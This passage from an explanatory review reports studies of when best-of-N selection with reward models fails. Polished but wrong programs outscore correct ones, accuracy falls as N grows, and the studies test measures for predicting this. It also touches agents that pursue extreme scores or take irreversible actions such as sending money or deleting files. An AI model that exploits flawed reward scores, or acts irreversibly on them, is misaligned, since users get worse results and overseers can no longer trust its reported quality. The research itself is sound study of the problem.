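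The studies above chose settings where best-of-N was likely to fail. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of reward models and found few clear failures. They used a public collection with 32 replies to each prompt, written by four language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They covered 13 reward models and five tasks (maths, science, general knowledge, following instructions, and short Python programs), which gave 65 combinations.

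The four highest-scoring replies were correct less often than the average reply in only six of these, all involving programming. With two of the reward models, Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B, best-of-32 was about 17 percentage points less accurate than a single reply. With Nemotron-340B, by far the largest, it was 7.6 points less accurate. In these cases selection lowered accuracy from the start, as with the second scoring model in the constructed example. Only Eurus-7B clearly showed the more familiar pattern of accuracy rising and then falling, with a peak at N = 2 and a drop of 5.9 points by N = 32.

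The wrong programs with high scores looked polished, in that they were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to run without syntax errors. The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. The replies that Eurus scored highest were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, and 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did.

In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, and four newer reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, no combination of reward model and dataset showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy as N increased. The only clear decline came when the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored MATH-500 answers without the questions, where accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at N = 256. Accuracy did not clearly fall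 when the researchers kept the usual chat format and put a placeholder in place of the question, so the unusual format may have caused the decline.

These results differ from those of Yu and colleagues, who saw accuracy rise and then fall on GSM8K with three reward models. Gui and colleagues also tested one of these, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B, but accuracy fell by only 0.7 points after its peak, a drop that could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues used a smaller language model to write the replies and a larger maximum N, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A reward model may be safe for choosing among one language model's replies but not another's.

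### Whether a developer can know in advance

Gui and colleagues also tested three measures for predicting where best-of-N will fail. They checked the answers to half of the prompts. If the four top-scoring replies on that half were worse than average, the researchers limited N to the value that had worked best there, then calculated the gain on the other half. The table shows how well each measure identified the cases where the limit helped. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

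| What the developer measures | Accuracy of the prediction | Does it require checked answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether top-scoring replies are worse than average | 0.983 | Yes |
| How often correct replies outscore incorrect ones | 0.972 | Yes |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | No |

The first two measures did about equally well, so on this evidence a developer doesn't need a special test of the tail. The six failing reward models were poor judges of programs in general, scoring correct programs above incorrect ones between 39% and 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In one of the researchers' simulations, however, the errors were largest for the worst options, and best-of-N lost much of its benefit at large N even though better options outscored worse ones 83% of the time.

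Limiting N improved accuracy by 9.2 points in the six failing combinations but by only 0.85 points on average across all 65. A simpler method, which picks at random but favours higher-ranked replies, improved accuracy by almost as much.

The poor result for the spread of scores casts some doubt on Hsu and colleagues' approach, which also looks only at scores. It doesn't refute that approach, because Hsu and colleagues use a different measure, which Gui and colleagues did not test. A more general reason for doubt is that the shape of the scores alone is not enough to tell whether the top replies are good. Suppose a developer replaces each score's distance from 1 with the square of that distance, so that 0.9 becomes 0.99. Then κ doubles, even though the replies keep the same order and true quality and best-of-N makes the same choice.

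Hsu and colleagues also acknowledge that their estimate is unreliable with fewer than about 50 replies and that the formula for converting it into α is a rule of thumb.

Gui and colleagues prove that checking best-of-N answers up to a given N cannot rule out a decline at larger N. Suppose one reply in 100,000 has a heavy-tailed error in its score, independent of its true quality. At N = 512, these errors can change accuracy by at most about half a percentage point. As N grows further, the errors eventually determine which reply is chosen, and accuracy falls back to that of a random reply. Similarly, 1,000 successful trials of an option cannot rule out a rare disaster.

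### What the experiments leave out

In nearly all of these experiments, a reply is either right or wrong. If the known option is right 80% of the time, an untested one can improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. So the studies test whether agents should trust high scores, but not whether they should pursue a small chance of a payoff that really is a million times larger.

The cautious rules also depend on a limited range of values. Huang and colleagues assume in their proofs that scores and true rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum, and Hsu and colleagues rescale scores to between 0 and 1. With an unbounded score, one extreme value can make this rescaling useless. Suppose one reply scores 1,000,000 and the rest score between 10 and 100. Dividing by the largest score puts the others at or below 0.0001. With α at 2 and λ at 0.1, their weights differ by less than 0.1%, so the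 agent picks among them almost at random.

The candidates are also texts, which the researchers can check and discard. A wrong answer affects one question, and the results are averages over hundreds of questions. An agent that sends money or deletes files may be unable to undo its choice, and it is hard to judge the worst result from an average.

The measure of true quality can itself be a learned score. Hsu and colleagues ran one test on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended requests with no single right answer, and used a second reward model to judge the chosen replies. The pattern was the same as on the maths tasks. But if both reward models overrate long replies, for example, choosing longer ones would raise the measured quality without making the replies better.
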